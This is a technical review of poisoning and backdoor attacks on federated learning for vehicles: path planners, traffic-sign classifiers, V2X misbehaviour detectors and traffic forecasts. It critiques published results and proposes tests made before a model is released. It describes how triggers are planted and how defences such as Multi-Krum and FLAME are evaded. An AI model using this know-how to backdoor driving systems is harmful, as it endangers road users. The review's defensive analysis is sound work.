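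A carmaker could test common conditions in well-mapped places using images from its own vehicles or a public dataset. Collecting enough examples of each rare condition is harder. With 50 pictures of flooded roads, the 10-point threshold amounts to five pictures. If all the test images came from one city, the test might not reveal that the model had become worse at recognising flooded gravel roads in the mountains. A carmaker with plenty of labelled images of every condition in every region would have much less need for federated learning.

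Liu and Papadimitratos don't say which images the server uses to choose models in their experiments. If it used the same images that produced the final scores, the published source recall would be somewhat too high.

The test also compares each model only with the one from the round before, so source recall could fall by 9 points in each of two successive rounds without triggering a rejection. In the published algorithm, the server also keeps the score of a rejected model, even though it goes back to the earlier model. If source recall drops from 75% to 60%, the server rejects the round but compares the next model with 60%, so a model that scored 55% would pass. Comparing each new model with the best accepted so far would solve both problems.

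### When subtraction is a poor approximation

Every car starts each round from the shared model, so a poisoned update that enters the model also changes the updates other cars compute in later rounds. Subtracting only the poisoned car's updates would leave those changes in place.

In the example above, the insider moved a parameter by −0.02. The model would then make more errors on honest cars' pictures of water, and those cars' updates would soon push the parameter back. If they have recovered 0.015 by the time of the ban, only 0.005 of the damage is left. When the server subtracts the insider's update, it still adds the full 0.02, so the parameter ends up 0.015 too high and the model could label pictures as water too readily.

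Liu and Papadimitratos include correction terms for these later effects in their derivation but drop them, arguing that the terms are small if the insider is banned early. The approximation is therefore least accurate when an insider goes unnoticed for a long time, which is also when there is most to undo.

They omit a second correction on the grounds that many cars take part. Without the banned car, the server would have averaged over one fewer participant, so each of the others would have had slightly more influence. With 14 accepted updates, the other contributions should be 14/13 times as large, an increase of about 8%. With five organisations, the increase is 25%, which is too much to ignore.

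The published algorithm introduces two further errors. The server adds the accepted updates to its running totals before it decides whether to keep the round. If it then rejects the round, the updates stay in the totals, so the server may later subtract contributions that never entered the model. The algorithm also divides by the number of cars that took part, whereas the derivation uses the number accepted. With 20 cars taking part and 14 accepted, this removes only 70% of a car's contribution. The two errors work in opposite directions, and the program used for the experiments may have neither.

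The exact solution is to retrain the model from the beginning without the banned cars, as the earlier defence FLDetector does, but Liu and Papadimitratos think this uses too many resources. A carmaker could reasonably use subtraction as a quick repair while it retrains the model, then compare the two results to measure the approximation's error.

Subtracting a banned car's past updates does the most harm when the ban was a mistake. If the server bans an honest car from a snowy region, the shared model can no longer learn from the car's future pictures, and subtraction also removes part of what the model had already learned about snow. The other cars can make up for this only if they have driven in snow too.

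## Hidden triggers in models that plan a path or read traffic signs

Flipped labels harm a whole class, so testing that class separately reveals the damage. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture, and then it gives the answer the attacker wanted.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes an attacker who wants a high attack success rate on inputs with the trigger and unchanged accuracy on all other inputs. It distinguishes artificial triggers, such as a white square in the corner of an image, from semantic triggers, which look like a natural part of the scene.

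Honest training also counteracts a backdoor less than it counteracts flipped labels. Honest cars' pictures of water counteract insiders' relabeled ones, but honest cars normally have no pictures of the trigger. Suppose one parameter multiplies a number that is 1 when the trigger is in view and 0 when it isn't. The parameter's gradient is proportional to that number, so it is 0 for every honest picture. If one insider among ten cars raises the parameter by 0.5 and the others don't change it, the mean rises by 0.05, and honest training doesn't lower it again.

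In a real network, the parameters that respond to the trigger also help the model recognise roads and signs. Training by honest participants therefore changes them, and the backdoor can fade once the insiders leave.

### Bending a predicted path

In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), Garg, Jönsson and colleagues at AI Sweden attacked a model that plans a car's path. They used the Zenseact Open Dataset. From a single camera image, the model predicts 17 points along the road ahead, the nearest 5 metres away. It learns from the path the car went on to drive, so nobody has to label the images.

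Four of the 40 simulated cars were malicious. The server drew ten cars in each of 30 rounds, so each round included one malicious car on average, and about three rounds in ten included none. Every car got 60 new images each round, because a real car may not have room to keep its old ones. The researchers assigned the images at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

Researchers designed two attacks. In FLStealth, a malicious car trains one model honestly, then trains another to make large errors while keeping its parameters close to those of the honest model. In the Off-Track Attack, the car adds a coloured square to some of its images and changes the recorded path to end in a right turn.

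Three of the tested defences compare updates. Multi-Krum averages the updates that are closest to one another, FLTrust gives more weight to those that resemble an update the server has trained itself, and the PCA defence also relies on honest updates being alike. The other three use the server's own test images. Loss Defence discards cars whose models make the largest errors, LFR checks how the combined model's error changes when it leaves a car out, and LossFusion runs both and keeps the better result. The table shows the average error in the predicted path, so lower is better.

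| Defence | No attack | FLStealth | Off-Track, ordinary images | Off-Track, images with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 342 billion | 3.19 | 3.52 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 4.69 | 3.24 | 3.30 |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 484 | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| PCA defence | 3.26 | 2.2 billion | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| LFR | 3.06 | 42.5 | 2.92 | 3.31 |
| Loss Defence | 3.03 | 3.03 | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.09 | 3.08 | 3.28 |

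Only Loss Defence and LossFusion withstood FLStealth, because they measure the errors it is designed to increase. LFR usually worked, but occasionally failed when a round included at least two malicious cars whose changes partly cancelled out. Removing only one of them made the combined model worse, so LFR kept them and removed four honest cars. With two malicious cars, this raises their share of the average from a fifth to a third.

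FLStealth's updates may look ordinary, but they produce a model with an error of 342 billion, and anyone who ran it on a few images would see that it was useless. The attack could waste a fleet's training, but the model would reach customers' cars only if nobody tested it.

The Off-Track Attack is more worrying because it hardly changed the error on ordinary images. With LFR, the poisoned model even scored slightly better than one trained without an attack. Adding the trigger raised the error by between 0.06 and 0.39. (The paper gives LFR's increase as 0.33, but the two scores it reports differ by 0.39.)

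Garg and colleagues contradict themselves on whether any defence stopped this attack. They first call Loss Defence and LossFusion effective because the error rose by only about 0.2, but then conclude that no existing defence effectively countered the attack. The conclusion has better support, since even with Multi-Krum, which had the smallest increase in error, the predicted paths showed that the model still responded to the trigger. A model trained with LossFusion also turned off course in a test with a street photograph.

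The average error is a poor measure of this attack. The insiders altered only the last five of the 17 points, so an extra error of 1 at each of them raises the average by 5/17, or about 0.29. The results also don't include an honestly trained model's error on images with the square, which may add some error simply by hiding part of the view. A more useful measure would be how often the trigger makes the predicted path leave the lane.

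Researchers knew that path models were vulnerable before anyone attacked them through federated learning. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, used natural-looking training examples to plant backdoors in models that predict how road users will move, without needing to know the models' design. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) warns that standard performance measures can't reveal such an attack and advises companies to inspect their training data by hand, which a federated server can't do because the data stays with the participants.

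The threat also applies to models that learn to drive by trial and reward. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that hides a second behavior in one participant's model. The model switches to this behavior only under particular conditions and performs well otherwise.

### Why there are no two classes to compare

FedTrident, the strongest of the tested defences against flipped road-surface labels, looks for two output neurons on which the cars disagree, such as "water" and "dry". The path model has 51 outputs, three coordinates for each of the 17 points. None of them stands for a class, and almost every image changes all of them. Insiders who bend the end of the path change the 15 outputs for the last five points, but so does an honest car that has spent the week on right-hand bends. A model that outputs only a steering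 angle has a single output, so FedTrident has no pair to find.

FedTrident would still pick two of the 51 outputs and use them to decide whose updates to discard, and the discarded updates could easily come from honest cars that had all driven along the same motorway. Comparing whole updates doesn't solve the problem either, because the insiders in the Off-Track Attack train normally on most of their images, so their updates look much like everyone else's.

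A traffic-sign classifier does have classes, but a backdoor produces less conflict between them than flipped labels would. An insider who trains the model to misread marked stop signs also trains it to read unmarked ones correctly, so the changes to the "stop" neuron partly cancel out.

### A stop sign with a blue cap

Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, planted such a backdoor in a classifier of German traffic signs. Eight participants held 500 pictures each, and all took part in every round. The two malicious participants each had 100 pictures of stop signs in which an image-editing model had placed a small blue cap above the sign. They labelled these pictures as a different right-of-way sign.

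The researchers compared a simple backdoor, trained on a mix of ordinary and altered pictures, with their own attack, SABLE. SABLE also trains the model to represent signs with and without the cap very differently, while keeping the update close to the shared model. The table shows accuracy on ordinary signs and the attack success rate on stop signs with the cap. FLAME and FilterFL are defences designed to remove backdoors.

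| Rule for combining updates | Accuracy, honest participants only | Accuracy with SABLE | Success, simple backdoor | Success, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 96.8% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 96.1% | 96.6% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 96.3% | 92.5% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 94.0% | 96.7% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 78.9% | 72.9% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

The simple backdoor was enough against four of the five rules. SABLE's refinements made a large difference only with Multi-Krum, where they lowered accuracy by about 4 points, a drop that a careful tester might notice. FilterFL did little to stop either attack, and models trained with it were less than 80% accurate even when every participant was honest.

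Accuracy rose slightly under three of the rules when the malicious participants joined, because they also contributed correctly labelled pictures. Two of the eight participants were malicious, which makes the attacker strong. The experiment resembles a consortium with two dishonest members more than a fleet of private cars.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a defence called FedBBA. On German and Belgian signs, FedBBA reduced attack success to between about 1.1% and 11%, while two rival defences left it between 23% and 76%. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at roughly 95% to 98%. FedBBA projects the updates onto the direction in which unusual ones stand out most, and gives less weight to participants with a suspicious record. SABLE is designed to make updates look normal,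 but Herath and colleagues didn't test it against FedBBA.

A model can be highly accurate and still contain a working backdoor. SABLE reached 100% success alongside 97.4% accuracy. In *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Mia and Amini, 2025), five of 20 participants planted a trigger in a traffic-light classifier and enlarged their updates to gain influence. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 51.3% when the updates were combined with a plain mean. Eleven of the 13 other rules kept it above 96%, but the study doesn't report how often the trigger worked, so it's unclear whether those rules stopped the backdoor.

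### From edited pictures to the road

Herath and colleagues say that someone could attach a cap to a real sign, but they tested only edited pictures. The same editing model produced the altered pictures for both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned to recognise faint traces of the editing instead of the cap. Testing the classifier on pictures edited the same way but without a cap would show whether it had.

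In a street test closer to real conditions, Garg and colleagues photographed a road in Singapore with a person displaying the trigger on a computer screen, then made a comparison image by removing the person with image-processing tools. The model predicted a reasonable path for the empty road. With the screen in view, it predicted a right turn, the opposite of the intended direction. So a trigger learned from edited images can still work when a camera photographs it, at least in this one scene.

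The test didn't involve a moving car. A car replans its path many times a second, so one bad prediction might barely move the steering wheel. The trigger would have to keep working as the car approached and the square changed in size and position.

*FIGhost* (2025) gives stronger evidence that physical triggers work, although it wasn't about federated learning. It marked traffic signs 60 centimetres across with fluorescent ink and activated the ink with an ultraviolet lamp. The trigger worked with the lamp and camera 5 metres away, and the detectors' average score on clean images fell by only 0.14%. But a car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in 0.36 seconds and would normally have read the sign well before getting that close. The surrounding light was also only 1,000 lux, and full daylight is much brighter, which would make the glow harder to see.

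### How long a planted behaviour lasts

Attackers may leave, or the server may ban them, while honest cars continue to train the model. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) measured how much of a backdoor remains after the attackers leave. Four of 100 participants planted a trigger in a model that classifies everyday photographs over 200 rounds, then left. The attack success rate fell from 87% to 53% after 100 rounds of training without them. With one attacker, it fell from 52% to 17%.

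The form of the trigger matters too. In another experiment, the four malicious participants each trained on a different piece of the trigger, placed in a separate corner of the image. Attack success then fell only from 93% to about 72%. On German traffic signs, an earlier attack that the paper reviews still succeeded 57.8% of the time after 120 honest rounds, though it used 14 malicious participants. There is no typical rate of decay, and 12 of the 19 attack studies in the review didn't report what happened after the attackers stopped.

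Garg and colleagues argue that an attacker who gets past the defences in a single round can give every car the trigger from then on. The backdoor's decay in these later experiments makes that doubtful, unless insiders keep renewing it. But honest training may still remove the backdoor too slowly to protect drivers. The road-surface classifier trained for only 60 rounds, so if the server banned an insider near the end, most of the backdoor would probably remain. A success rate of 53% is also high when a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

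### What to check before releasing a model

A carmaker can test the shared model before sending it to customers' cars, without seeing any individual update. The simplest check is to run the new model and the previous one on the same images and examine where their answers differ. This would expose FLStealth at once. The check can't reveal a backdoor unless the images include the trigger, and even then both models may give the same wrong answer if the previous one has the same backdoor. Comparing the new model with one that the carmaker has trained only on its own recordings is safer.

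Held-out scenarios are recordings that no participant has used for training. Testers can add objects such as stickers on signs or screens beside the road to these recordings, then compare the model's output with and without each object. They should examine the largest changes individually, since an average over all images could hide them. A simulator can then show whether a changed path would take the car out of its lane.

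Testers still have to think of the right object, because they are unlikely to come across it by chance. Garg and colleagues had about 8,000 images left over for testing and defence. If a trigger occurs naturally in one picture in 100,000, a set that size has about an 8% chance of containing it.

A carmaker can search a model for a hidden trigger without knowing what the trigger looks like. A method called Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that makes a classifier give the same answer for every kind of picture. If adding a small patch makes the model classify every sign as a priority sign, the model probably has a backdoor. The carmaker can then retrain it on pictures that have the patch and the correct labels.

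Lian and colleagues tried this repair with 100 clean images. It reduced attack success from 87% to 21% when the trigger was compact, but only from 93% to 58% when its pieces were in the corners. Ordinary accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.6 points. Two simpler repairs, which retrained the model on the clean images with or without first removing little-used parts of the network, lowered accuracy by about 5 points and left the backdoor working. All the models tested had backdoors, so the test doesn't show how often the search would wrongly flag a clean model.

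A search for one patch that changes every sign could also miss a trigger like the blue cap, which the insiders trained to work on stop signs. To find it, testers would have to run a separate search for each pairing of an original sign with the sign it is mistaken for. The full German collection has 43 types of sign, so they would need 1,806 searches instead of 43.

If a search finds a pattern, testers should also try parts of it. In models trained on separate pieces of a trigger, the most effective single piece typically worked 86% as often as the whole trigger. The Neural Cleanse repair weakened the pieces too. None of the 15 earlier papers that Lian and colleagues checked had tested pieces separately.

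These searches tested classifiers. For a path model, the carmaker would instead look for a small, visible change that bends the predicted path in the same direction across many different scenes. Small changes can also mislead models that have no hidden trigger, so the carmaker would need to try the same change on a model it trusts. If the change sends the new model's path off the road but not the trusted model's, the carmaker has good reason to hold back the release.

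## Attacks on the models that detect false vehicle messages

Some jointly trained models protect a car by detecting false messages from other vehicles. An attacker who poisons such a model disables this defence and can later send false messages that the model would otherwise have caught.

Connected vehicles broadcast a short safety message about ten times a second. *Multi-Modal Intelligent Traffic Signal Systems Basic Safety Message*, a US government data page, lists the message's contents as position, heading, speed, acceleration and optional event data. Other cars use these messages to warn drivers of emergency braking ahead, traffic crossing a junction or a risky left turn, according to Iteris' *VS02*.

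A false message can trigger a needless warning or suppress a necessary one. If a sender reports emergency braking that isn't happening, the cars behind may brake hard and cause a collision. One simulated attack shifts a car's reported position by about 290 metres, so a car about to enter a junction at 50 km/h would seem to be 21 seconds away. Even correct values mislead if they arrive late, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) includes an attack that delays messages. At 100 km/h, a one-second delay misplaces the car by 28 metres. An attacker can also flood the channel with messages.

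Vehicles sign their messages, but a signature doesn't make the contents true (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018, *VeReMi*). A detector therefore checks whether a message is plausible. For example, a car that reports a speed of 50 km/h shouldn't move 100 metres in a second.

Other detectors monitor the network inside the car, usually a CAN bus, over which the car's control units exchange short messages. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) explains that CAN has no built-in security. An attacker who gains access can inject messages, silence a control unit, or silence one and then imitate it. Imitation is especially hard to detect because the timing of the traffic barely changes. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on CAN Intrusion Detection* (Digregorio, Cainazzo and colleagues, 2025) compares joint training of such a detector with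 centralised training and judges joint training feasible.

### Simulated messages with known answers

Most of the experiments below use VeReMi, a family of simulated message logs. The first version, from 2018, has 225 simulations of 100 seconds each, based on traffic in Luxembourg, and its only attacks are false positions. *VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added sensor errors, more kinds of attack and more data.

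Researchers can label these messages because the simulator records where every car really was. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) describes labeling each message by comparing its transmitted values with that record. A real car has no such record. It may be able to check a message from a car in view against its own camera or radar, but these messages are useful partly because they come from cars the driver can't see. A real fleet would therefore struggle to obtain the labels that the experiments start with.

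Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, tested whether cars detect attacks better by exchanging models with the cars in radio range, without a server. They simulated 100 cars, 94 of which had data, in the morning rush hour. They used 64,779 messages to train and test detectors for flooding. The model takes 22 inputs and has only about 7,100 parameters.

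Training together raised the cars' average accuracy from 68.1% to 80.0%, and the worst car's accuracy from 47.2% to 70.4%. Cars in larger connected groups tended to do better. But at 80% accuracy, one verdict in five is still wrong, or about two a second for a neighbour that sends ten messages a second. A usable system would have to combine many verdicts before acting.

### Poisoning that leaves the labels alone

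*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies insiders who change messages and leave every label as it was, unlike the insiders who attacked the road-surface classifier by changing labels. They give a tenth of the honest messages in their training data extreme values typical of false messages. The shared model then learns that messages with such values can be honest.

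An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose one of the model's inputs is the number of messages a sender transmits per second. Honest cars send about 10, flooding cars send between 30 and 100, and only 1% of the false messages come from senders near 100. If each of 94 cars holds 300 honest and 300 false messages, the whole fleet has 282 false messages with a rate near 100. One insider who changes the rate to 100 in a tenth of its honest messages adds 30 messages with that rate that are labelled honest. Ten insiders add 300, and 40 add 1,200. The model may then accept floods at 100 messages per second while still catching those at 50.

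As with flipped labels, overall accuracy would barely fall, because messages near 100 make up only 0.5% of the total. Sagduyu and colleagues found the same pattern on VeReMi Extension, where accuracy on unaltered messages stayed nearly constant as the number of compromised cars grew, while attack success increased significantly. They plot both results but give no percentages in the text.

Researchers call this a "clean-label" attack, but the labels are correct only for the original messages. The insider gives an honest message the values of a false one and keeps the "honest" label, which is then wrong. Checking the labels against a list of known attackers would not reveal the change.

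The attack also resembles a backdoor more than its description suggests. Sagduyu and colleagues say it uses no learned trigger, but they measure success by writing the same extreme values into false test messages and counting how many the model accepts. Those values act as a trigger, and the paper calls the unaltered test data "non-triggered". The results don't show that ordinary false messages get through more often.

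An attacker on the road would also have to produce those values by radio. A sender can choose the position and speed it reports, but some of the model's inputs compare its message with other vehicles' reports. In related experiments on the same data, the inputs include the signal's angle of arrival, which the receiver measures. Sagduyu and colleagues changed the numbers in the test data directly and don't name the inputs they changed, so it is uncertain how much of the attack would still work by radio.

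### A defence that relabels suspicious messages

The proposed defence goes through each car's training data once, before joint training starts, and looks for messages labelled honest that resemble false ones. It combines five clues:

- The message is closer to the average false message than to the average honest one.
- Several of its values are extreme even for false messages.
- Many of the 11 most similar messages are labelled false.
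- The model finds the "honest" label surprising.
- The data contains near-identical copies of the message.

The first clue has the most weight. For each selected input, it compares the message's value x with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each class:

> score = sum of ((x − μ_honest) / σ_honest)² − sum of ((x − μ_false) / σ_false)²

Suppose honest senders average 10 messages a second with a standard deviation of 10, and false ones average 60 with a standard deviation of 20. A message altered to show 100 is 9 standard deviations from the honest average and 2 from the false one, so it scores 9² − 2² = 77. An ordinary honest message at 10 scores 0² − 2.5² = −6.25. The defence relabels the most suspicious messages as false and may discard others. In the experiments, it kept attack success low without reducing accuracy on unaltered messages.

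The defence can miss altered messages when there are many of them, because it compares each message's score with the average. It treats a message as suspicious only if its score is at least 2.25 standard deviations above the average for messages labelled honest in the same car. Suppose the altered messages in that group all share one high score and the rest share one low score. If a tenth are altered, they score 3 standard deviations above the average, which exceeds the threshold. If a fifth are altered, they score only 2 standard deviations above it, and the defence would miss all of them. The experiments used a poisoning rate of one tenth.

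Relabelling could also teach a detector to reject honest messages with extreme values, such as those sent during emergency braking. The detector would then suppress the warnings that matter most, and this too would barely show in its overall accuracy.

#### Who runs the defence?

The defence needs the car's raw training data, so it has to run inside the car. An attacker who controls the car's software can switch the defence off, or alter the data after it has run. The defence can therefore protect a car whose stored data an attacker has corrupted only if the training software is still trustworthy. A carmaker might protect that software by running the cleaning and the training in a protected part of the computer, but the experiments did not test this.

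Honest cars can't clean an insider's data because they receive only its model. They could test that model on their own messages before averaging it with theirs, but the attack barely changes accuracy on those messages. A server, if there is one, could exclude unusual updates, as *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes for detectors that insiders push towards missing attacks. The paper acknowledges that this depends on an honest majority, and it also recommends monitoring detection rates across the fleet. Excluding unusual updates may also fail because an insider's update can look ordinary, as with the path-planning backdoor.

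### When attacking and defending pay

Sagduyu and colleagues also treat the attack as a game between an attacker and a defender. Each chooses whether to act, and acting reduces its own utility. The attacker gains utility equal to the probability that the attack succeeds, and the defender loses the same amount.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an attack succeeds 60% of the time without the defence and 10% with it. Attacking uses resources valued at 0.30 and defending uses resources valued at 0.20, on the same scale as the probabilities.

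| | Attacker attacks | Attacker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Defender defends | Defender −0.30, attacker −0.20 | Defender −0.20, attacker 0 |
| Defender does nothing | Defender −0.60, attacker +0.30 | Defender 0, attacker 0 |

No box in this table is stable. If nobody defends, attacking pays. Once there are attacks, defending pays, because it cuts the defender's loss from 0.60 to 0.30. Attacking then loses money and stops, which makes the defence a waste, and the cycle starts again. The only equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone, is for both to act at random with certain probabilities:

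> probability of attack = cost of defence / reduction in attack success = 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%
>
> probability of defence = (undefended success − cost of attack) / reduction in attack success = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%

With these probabilities, the attacker's average gain is zero whether or not it attacks, and the defender loses 0.24 on average whether or not it defends. Other costs give different outcomes.

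| Cost of attack | Cost of defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | The attacker attacks and the defender defends |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | The attacker attacks and the defender does nothing |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | Both randomise |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Neither acts |

In the first row, attacking costs so little that it is worthwhile even with a 10% chance of success. In the second, the defence costs more than the 0.50 it saves.

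When both sides randomise, raising the cost of attacking can make successful attacks more likely. If that cost rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the defender defends less often, only 20% of the time, but the attacker still attacks 40% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack rises from 12% to 20%. Lowering the cost of defence works better: a reduction from 0.20 to 0.05 cuts the attack rate to 10% and the overall chance of a successful attack to 3%.

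The formulas of Sagduyu and colleagues show that attacks stop completely only when they cost more than they would gain against an undefended system. A stronger defence doesn't change that threshold, but it can make attacks rarer when their cost is below it. This is a weaker result than the paper's conclusion that a stronger defence moves the system towards no attacks.

The game leaves out much of what would determine a carmaker's decision. It measures loss as the probability of fooling the detector rather than the number of crashes, and a carmaker that counted injuries would find almost any affordable defence worthwhile. The analysis also assumes that an attack costs the same however many cars are compromised. If each car cost 0.02 to compromise, 40 cars would cost 0.80, and the attack in the example would no longer be worthwhile.

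### Flipped labels and triggers in car-to-car training

Two earlier studies by the same group tested more familiar attacks on the detector for flooding. In the one described above, Demir and colleagues flipped all the training labels in the 47 cars with the most accurate models of their own. Average accuracy fell to 66.2%, slightly less than the cars achieved by training alone without an attack. With 70 poisoned cars, it was 53.1%, little better than chance. Jamming can also undo the benefit of joint training, because a car that receives no models from its neighbours has to train alone.

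Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, flipped labels only from "malicious" to "benign", so that the detector would miss attacks. A car training alone missed 23% of malicious messages when no labels were flipped, 54% when half of its malicious labels were flipped, and all of them when every malicious label was flipped. The table shows the average share of malicious messages missed when cars trained jointly and the attacker targeted those with the most connections.

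| Poisoned cars | Half the labels flipped | All the labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46.2% | 55.1% |
| 47 | 54.5% | 67.2% |
| 70 | 67.9% | 84.5% |

Two of these figures differ from the paper's, which appear to be wrong. The paper gives 80.8% for 47 cars with all labels flipped and 84.0% for 70 cars with half flipped, but in both rows the shares of malicious messages missed and caught add up to more than 100%. Swapping two columns makes both rows consistent. The correction also removes the paper's evidence that choosing the most connected cars is the strongest strategy, because choosing cars in the largest connected groups then does slightly more damage, 64% on average compared with 63%.

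The same study planted a backdoor that made the detector accept malicious messages reporting a particular position. When a car trained alone, altering 10% of its training data made the trigger work 94% of the time, while the share of malicious messages without the trigger that the detector missed stayed at about 26%. In joint training, poisoning ten cars gave an average success rate of just over 20%, and reaching 90% took 70 cars. Demir and colleagues conclude that joint training provides substantial resilience.

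That is true for an attacker who wants to fool one particular car, but not for one who wants to fool as many cars as possible. If ten of 94 cars trained alone with poisoned data, the trigger would work 94% of the time in those ten and, based on the unpoisoned car in the study, 1.5% of the time in the rest. The average would be about 11%, roughly half the figure for joint training. With 70 poisoned cars, the average would be about 70%, compared with 90% for joint training. These estimates rely on results from a single car, but they suggest that joint training weakens the attack in each compromised car and spreads it to cars the attacker never touched.

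Demir and colleagues' defence against flipped labels sorts each car's messages into two clusters and flags any message labelled benign that lies closer to the malicious cluster. The version they went on to use flagged 78% of the altered messages, but also 27% of the benign ones. Removing the flagged messages still improved detection by 23% on average. A second filter, which removes messages with unusual positions, improved detection under the backdoor attack by about 38%. Both filters clean the data inside each car, so an attacker who controls the car's software could bypass them too.

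### What a reported accuracy is worth

Many papers report detectors with much higher accuracy than 80%. *Lightweight Privacy-Preserving IDS for ITS* (Zha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a jointly trained detector that reached 99.65% on the CICIoV2024 vehicle dataset and 99.10% on the Car-Hacking dataset. Five months later, *SoK: Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Vehicular Networks* (Shahsavari, Nourmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 60 publications on such detectors and found four recurring faults: artificially even data, trivial benchmarks, weak tests against attackers and neglect of the CAN bus's real-time limits.

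Zha and colleagues avoid the first fault because their method covers both even and uneven data. The car-to-car studies also do reasonably well here, since each simulated car keeps the messages it received and the number of training messages varies from 86 to 2,514.

The benchmarks are a more serious reason to doubt the high scores. Koltai and colleagues note that the Car-Hacking dataset contains attacks on a stationary car but normal messages from a moving one. A model could therefore score well partly by learning to detect whether the car was moving. They tested five detectors, none of them jointly trained, on seven datasets and measured F1 scores, which are high only if a detector finds most attacks and raises few false alarms. One detector scored 99.9% on the data its designers had used, but 30% on an Opel Astra and 23% on a Renault Clio. Another scored 30% on the Astra and 89% on the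 Clio, although the attacks on both cars were identical.

Even on good data, a model can have high overall accuracy but fail on a rare class, as happened with flooded roads. If a car's internal network carried 2,000 messages a second, a model with 99.65% accuracy would make seven errors a second.

VeReMi Extension is now too easy a test for detectors. VeReMi's *Datasets* page lists an outdated traffic scenario and the lack of fixed training and test sets among the dataset's limitations. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that simulates traffic in Ingolstadt and includes 15 attacks, such as feigned braking. Its training and test messages come from separate areas, so a model can't succeed by memorising one stretch of road. The paper reports that these attacks were harder to detect, but the poisoning studies described here did not use the new version.

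The attackers considered in the newer work are also weak. Zha and colleagues record updates on a blockchain, which can't show whether a car trained honestly. Sagduyu and colleagues test a dishonest participant, but not one that knows about the relabelling defence and adapts to it. One of the five clues works because the insider writes the same values into every altered message, and a more careful insider could vary them.

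A detector must identify a false braking message before the car brakes. Zha and colleagues' model for the CICIoV2024 data has 9,861 parameters and takes up 0.038 MB, which should help on a small control unit, but memory use doesn't measure delay. Demir and colleagues ran their later experiments on a desktop graphics card, where one round of training took 4.6 seconds. At that speed, their 201 rounds would take about 15 minutes, during which cars on the road could move out of one another's range many times.

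## Traffic forecasts trained jointly by road operators

The participants in a joint traffic forecast might be a city, a motorway company, a transit agency and a taxi firm instead of thousands of cars. *Federated Learning Frameworks for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Vela Romo, Tripp-Barba and colleagues, 2026) describes such participants as long-lived, each gathering data from many devices.

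Operators forecast flow (the number of vehicles that pass a point in, say, five minutes), average speed, and the travel time calculated from that speed. No one has to label the data for these forecasts. If a model predicts that 120 vehicles will pass a detector in the next five minutes, the detector's count at the end of that time is the correct answer.

Operators have privacy reasons not to pool their records, since road cameras, for example, record number plates. *FedeRICo* (Orozco, Luo and Wahlström, 2026) adds that a region's usual demand and commuting pattern can be commercially sensitive even when they identify nobody.

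### From FedGRU to current results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-preserving Traffic Flow Prediction*, proposed an early joint forecast called FedGRU. It uses a gated recurrent unit, a network that reads measurements one at a time and keeps a running memory:

> new memory = z × old memory + (1 − z) × candidate

The network uses the latest reading and the old memory to compute a candidate value for the new memory and a gate z, a number between 0 and 1. The new memory is a weighted average, with weight z on the old value and 1 − z on the candidate. If the old value is 0.5, the candidate is 1.0 and z is 0.8, the new value is 0.6. Training adjusts how z depends on the readings, so the memory can change quickly when a jam forms and slowly otherwise. Each organisation trains a copy of the network on its own traffic counts, and the server averages the copies, as it would with copies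 trained by cars.

Liu and colleagues used flow data from California's motorway detectors for January to March 2013, keeping March for testing. They divided the data equally among 20 simulated organisations, but their main comparison used two participants. The average error of FedGRU, their federated network, was 7.96 vehicles per five minutes, 11% more than the 7.20 of the same network trained on pooled data.

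According to the abstract, FedGRU's accuracy is 90.96% higher than that of other advanced models, but the results don't support this. In the text, its error is 9.04% lower than that of the weakest competing model, and 100 minus 9.04 is 90.96, so the abstract's figure probably comes from a mistaken subtraction.

Dividing the organisations into ten groups by location before training reduced the error to 6.85, which was lower than the pooled model's. The pooled model had no such grouping, so this doesn't show that joint training beats pooling. If all 20 organisations took part, the ten groups would average two members each, and one dishonest member in a group that size would supply half of its updates.

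Orozco and colleagues report more recent results for models that use an hour of measurements from Californian roads to predict the next hour. The table shows the average error, in miles per hour for speed and vehicles per five minutes for flow. The models in all three columns are based on the same type of network.

| Data | Pooled training | Federated averaging | FedeRICo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, speed | 3.09 | 3.93 | 3.19 |
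| Bay Area, speed | 1.61 | 1.86 | 1.67 |
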